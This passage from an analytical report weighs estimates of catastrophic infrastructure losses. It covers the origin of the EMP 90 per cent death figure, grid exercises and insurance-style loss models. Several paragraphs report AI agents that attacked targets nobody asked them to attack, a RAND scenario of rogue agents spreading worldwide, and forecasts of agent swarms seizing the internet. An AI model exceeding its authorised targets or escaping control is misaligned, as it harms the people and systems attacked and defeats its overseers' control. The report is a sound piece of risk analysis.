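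A much more frightening claim, which has circulated for years, is that a year-long national blackout would kill up to 90 per cent of the US population. It comes from a discussion of nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a burst of energy, called an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), that can damage electronics and power equipment over a huge area. Congress set up a commission to study the danger, and its chairman, William Graham, testified in July 2008.

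The number came from a novel, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the unpublished *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack leaves 90 per cent of Americans dead within a year, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country with 300 million people, and that about 30 million could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

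Graham's reasoning is thin. The United States had about 76 million people in 1900, when very few homes had electricity. Modern Americans lack the horses, tools and skills of 1900, so fewer might survive a sudden return to that way of life, but Graham gave no calculation of how many. Bartlett's scenario was also extreme, with no electricity, hardly any communications or transport, and large transformers that would take about a year and a half to replace. Graham's answer left out food from abroad and the possibility that engineers would restore power to some places before others.

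People then cited the number with more confidence than the evidence for it justified. In testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), Peter Pry, a campaigner for protecting the grid, said that such events "could kill 9 of 10 Americans". Power Magazine reports that the former CIA director James Woolsey gave senators two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds and 90 per cent of the population, and attributed both to the commission's 2008 report. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes an expert named Wood, who gave the commission's estimate more loosely as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". By 2016, according to Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic-pulse catastrophe* (2016), the nine-in-ten claim had reached the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal*. The government audit report that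 prompted the article mentioned only long power cuts over broad areas.

In their 2019 review, *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, Weiss and Weiss found no published model behind the figure and could not trace it to a primary source. They take the danger of EMP seriously and think people who doubt it have been too successful, so they had no obvious reason to dismiss the claim. They also say that the commission's chairman, Graham, gave no estimate of deaths, which overlooks his answer to Bartlett. Gregory Kiley, another critic of the figure, said that it came from the novel. In *EMP threat needs to be taken seriously* (Washington Examiner, 2017), Pry called this "completely false" and cited Graham's testimony as the real source. But Graham endorsed the number while answering a question about the novel, so his testimony supports Kiley's account of where it started.

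Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria is the nearest thing to a test of the claim. It had about 900 excess deaths per million people, whereas the claim implies 900,000. Puerto Rico had help from the mainland, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but for the claim to be true, the loss of outside help would have to make a blackout about a thousand times as deadly.

The figure of 90 per cent therefore deserves almost no weight. A national blackout could kill far fewer people and still be among the worst disasters in American history, since 1 per cent of the population is more than three million people. A proper estimate of the toll would require modelling how long food, clean water and medicines would last and how much of each the government could replace.

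### What exercises can show about recovery

Exercises could in principle provide the recovery times that loss scenarios assume, but most don't, because no one will black out a real region to measure how long restoration takes.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, has run an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. Hundreds of organisations rehearse their response to simulated cyber and physical attacks. A recurring recommendation is to have communications that work when ordinary telephone and internet services fail. Such a failure slowed Rogers' engineers in 2022. But the organisers decide how much damage the attackers do, so GridEx is better at revealing that two control rooms can't reach each other than at estimating how long repairs would take.

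In 2018 the US military's research agency, DARPA, had crews practise restarting a small isolated grid on Plum Island, off New York, during a simulated cyberattack. Exercises like this test restoration against an opponent, though a small island's grid is much easier to restart than a region's.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report a RAND exercise on decision-making, which they ran four times, starting in the spring of 2025, with 50 participants in all. About a third were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers in two rounds that together took two hours. In the first, a cyberattack of unknown origin hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside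 anyone's control were responsible and had spread around the world.

The response the participants favored depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare for war. If the agents were acting on their own, they thought the United States would need China's help to contain them. They saw these responses as incompatible, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could have made the right response impossible a week later.

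Many participants thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible. That judgement partly reflects the script, in which the agents had already spread through the world's networks. The participants' requests are more useful: backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, a way to shut down particular machines, and a plan written before the crisis. They were also unsure how much harm their own emergency measures would do. A government that shuts down a water or power system to protect it may cause the outage it is trying to prevent, much as Colonial Pipeline did when it stopped its own fuel deliveries.

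The exercise treated the attack as a national emergency, although the 26 deaths in the script would not meet California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries unless enough other people were seriously injured. RAND's funders include philanthropists who support a lot of work on AI risk, but RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

### Forecasts and the people who make them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The swarm would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

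Amodei cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic, and that capabilities are growing quickly.

This forecast is about what agents could do between about March and September 2027, not what they will do, so a quiet 2027 would not prove it wrong. Its damage estimate is also a large extrapolation, since even $200 billion would be about 20 times the cost of NotPetya. A botnet needs its hijacked machines to keep running, so Amodei's scenario is more like Pizarro's capture of a working empire than a society whose hubs have stopped.

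*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports several objections from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that the internet runs on too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover to be realistic. That is a good argument against the claim that agents could take over the "entire" internet, but a weaker one against the damage estimate, because CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed less than 1 per cent of Windows computers and still cost large American companies billions. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, whose view is closer to Amodei's, said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

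Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that an ordinary botnet is cheap to run, whereas a swarm needs models and a great deal of computing. The company behind a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing. This objection is strongest for swarms run by criminals. It is less reassuring about a swarm that escapes control inside an AI developer, because the developer is already paying for the computing, though it can also turn that computing off.

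Greg Notch of Expel complained that Amodei had not shown how the concept would become reality. The criticism is fair at least for the damage estimate, because the essay doesn't explain how a botnet would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The participants in this argument have commercial interests in it. Anthropic, Amodei's company, benefits if people think its products are powerful. Rules that slow the industry would also slow Anthropic, but might hurt its rivals more. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Most of the specialists work for companies that sell protection, which gain from fear of attacks but also from the belief that familiar defences still work.

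Britain's official forecast is much more modest. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, considers such attacks likely. Horne did not say that they would succeed or how much damage they would do. One AI-assisted ransomware attack on a water company might fulfil the forecast. In its annual report, the NCSC also expects attackers to use AI more to scale up existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. A week earlier, though, governments and companies had hurried to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in software that about 70 per cent of websites use.

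Axios' *The Big One* asked seven former officials and other experts about a major AI-enabled attack. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called one "assured", perhaps in one year or five. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects an attack on a few targets or one industry, because using the best methods on everything at once would waste them. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, suggested that a state that had already infiltrated food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage.

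The investment firm Bridgewater estimates a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. An investor may profit from acting on such a view, or from persuading clients of it. The estimate can be tested, but only slowly, because even if it is right, there is a two-in-three chance that the year passes without such an attack. Interviewing many people doesn't help much either. Axios drew on more than 50 interviews for *AI 2027: The reckoning* (November 2026), but people who read the same reports and talk to one another do not provide 50 independent estimates.

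### Joining stories to probabilities

To work out an expected loss, an analyst needs both how often an event happens and how much it costs. *Dark Speculation* uses a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the random number of events, and each Z is the loss from one event. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how many events there are, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event. In Lloyd's payments scenario, the expected yearly loss of $140 billion is 4 per cent of the average loss per attack, $3.5 trillion, which implies about one attack every 25 years.

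Most of the other estimates cover either how likely an event is or how severe it would be, but not both. The New York Fed study estimates consequences but not frequency, and Amodei gives a possible cost but no probability. Bridgewater gives a probability but doesn't state the size of the event.

The worst cases can dominate an estimate of expected loss. In Lloyd's scenario, the mildest version contributes about $77 billion of the expected loss and the worst only $16 billion. But a hypothetical fourth version, a lasting collapse costing $1,000 trillion (roughly nine years of world output), would add $100 billion if it had a one-in-10,000 chance each year, raising the total by about 70 per cent. At one in a million, it would add only $1 billion. No available data can distinguish between those two probabilities, so nobody can say with much confidence whether hubs get less weight than their expected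 loss warrants.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to make such guesses less arbitrary. One group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what might stop them. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The writers then revise their accounts or add new ones, and the process repeats. Decision-makers receive a summary. Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, with the time, place and weather specified.

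Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is sensible, because details make a story more convincing even though each added condition can only make it less likely. A writer who has spent weeks on a story about a failed payment system is probably not the best person to judge its chances. The process might also reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters can object to specific steps when an account has to explain each one. But the underwriters' own knowledge would still be limited, and several rounds of revision could make a guess look more precise than it is.

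The most basic gap is that the list of possible events is incomplete. An analyst can't assign a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, and a list drawn from past disasters will leave out anything worse than them. Part of the list is easy to write for hubs, because grids, payment systems and cloud services have all failed before. But analysts don't know how often attackers try and fail, which organisations would lose service together, or how long restoration would take while an attack continued. Companies and governments hold some of this information in incident records and registers of suppliers, but they have reasons to keep it private. Data on restoration times under attack would mostly have to come from exercises that measure them.
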